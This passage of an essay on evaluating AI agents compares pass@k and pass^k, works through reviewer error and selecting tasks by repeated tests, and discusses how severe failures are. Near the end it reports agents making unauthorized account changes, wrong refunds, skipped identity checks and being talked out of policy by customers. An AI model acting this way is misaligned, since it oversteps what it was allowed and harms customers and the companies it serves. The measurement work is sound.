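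Khanal and colleagues' measure of variability also depends on capability. It divides the variance of success across the two longer groups of tasks by the variance across the two shorter ones. If each task either succeeds or fails, the variance is m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate. For Qwen3 32B, averages of 72.7% and 48.8% give a ratio of 1.26, which matches the reported value. For GLM-4.5 Air, the same calculation gives 2.35, and the paper reports 2.37. Khanal and colleagues call a high ratio a sign of capability, but the two averages mostly determine it, so it is little help in judging whether repeated runs of a task agree.

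### Choosing between pass@k and pass^k

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act with less supervision. They think coding assistants have spread despite their mistakes partly because programmers review the work before using it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. Anthropic's advice to choose the metric by product leads to much the same division between assistants and autonomous agents.

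pass@k fits the assistant only if the check is good. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct attempt but also lets through 20% of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until the reviewer accepts something. The share of accepted results that are correct is then

$$\frac{p}{p+0.2\,(1-p)}$$

With p = 0.5, 83% of the accepted results are correct. With p = 0.1, only 36% are, even though pass@k approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. More attempts can't correct a reviewer's mistakes. When a person checks the results, every failed attempt also takes up their time, which pass@k doesn't measure.

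When an action can't be undone, pass@k is the wrong measure, but pass^k isn't necessarily the right one. If an agent handles 1,000 refunds with a 95% success rate, about 50 will go wrong, whether the failures are scattered or concentrated in a few kinds of request. If every wrong refund costs the same and the test tasks resemble the real requests, pass^1 is enough to estimate the total cost.

pass^k becomes the right measure when the same job has to succeed repeatedly and one failure spoils the series. An example is an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night, where each night's work builds on the last. It is also useful for deciding which jobs to give an agent at all. Suppose a company tries each kind of request four times and automates only those that succeed every time. The share it can automate is pass^4, and the success rate on the next run of those requests is pass^5 divided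 by pass^4.

Under the beta distribution that matches GPT-4o's retail figures, 35% of requests would pass all four test runs, and the agent would succeed on 90% of further runs of those requests, compared with 61% without selection. Requiring eight successes would leave 25% of requests, with a success rate of 94%. If an agent had a 60% chance of success on every request, 13% of requests would still pass four test runs, but the agent would fail 40% of further runs on those too. Testing can identify the requests an agent handles more reliably only if its success probability differs between requests.

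Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use. Such a rule also needs a minimum success rate, since an agent that fails every run would meet any consistency requirement.

### How bad a failure is

pass@k and pass^k both count a polite refusal and a refund to the wrong person as one failure each. Li and colleagues' data show how much that can hide. They used fixed rules to sort failed runs by their main visible fault. One category covers runs in which the agent successfully changed a record but left it in the wrong state. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same single-run success rate, 66.5% and 65.4%. Wrong changes account for 2.0% of Claude's failures and 8.3% of GPT-5.4's, or about 0.7% and 2.9% of all their runs. For o3-pro, the figure is about 22% of all runs.

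These figures are rough because each failed run has only one label. A run in the largest category, where the agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, may also have left a wrong record. Still, a company that lets an agent edit customer accounts would want to know about a fourfold difference that neither success metric shows.

Rabanser and colleagues try to measure severity directly. In the airline tasks, a language model looks for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where a customer talked the agent out of the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Each violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on its severity, and the safety score is

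$$1 - (\text{share of tasks with a violation}) \times (\text{average severity of those violations})$$

The safety score is kept out of overall reliability because an average can hide rare disasters, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, while one that commits a severe violation in 1% scores 0.99. If the severe violation exposes a customer's personal data, the company may well prefer the first agent despite its lower score.
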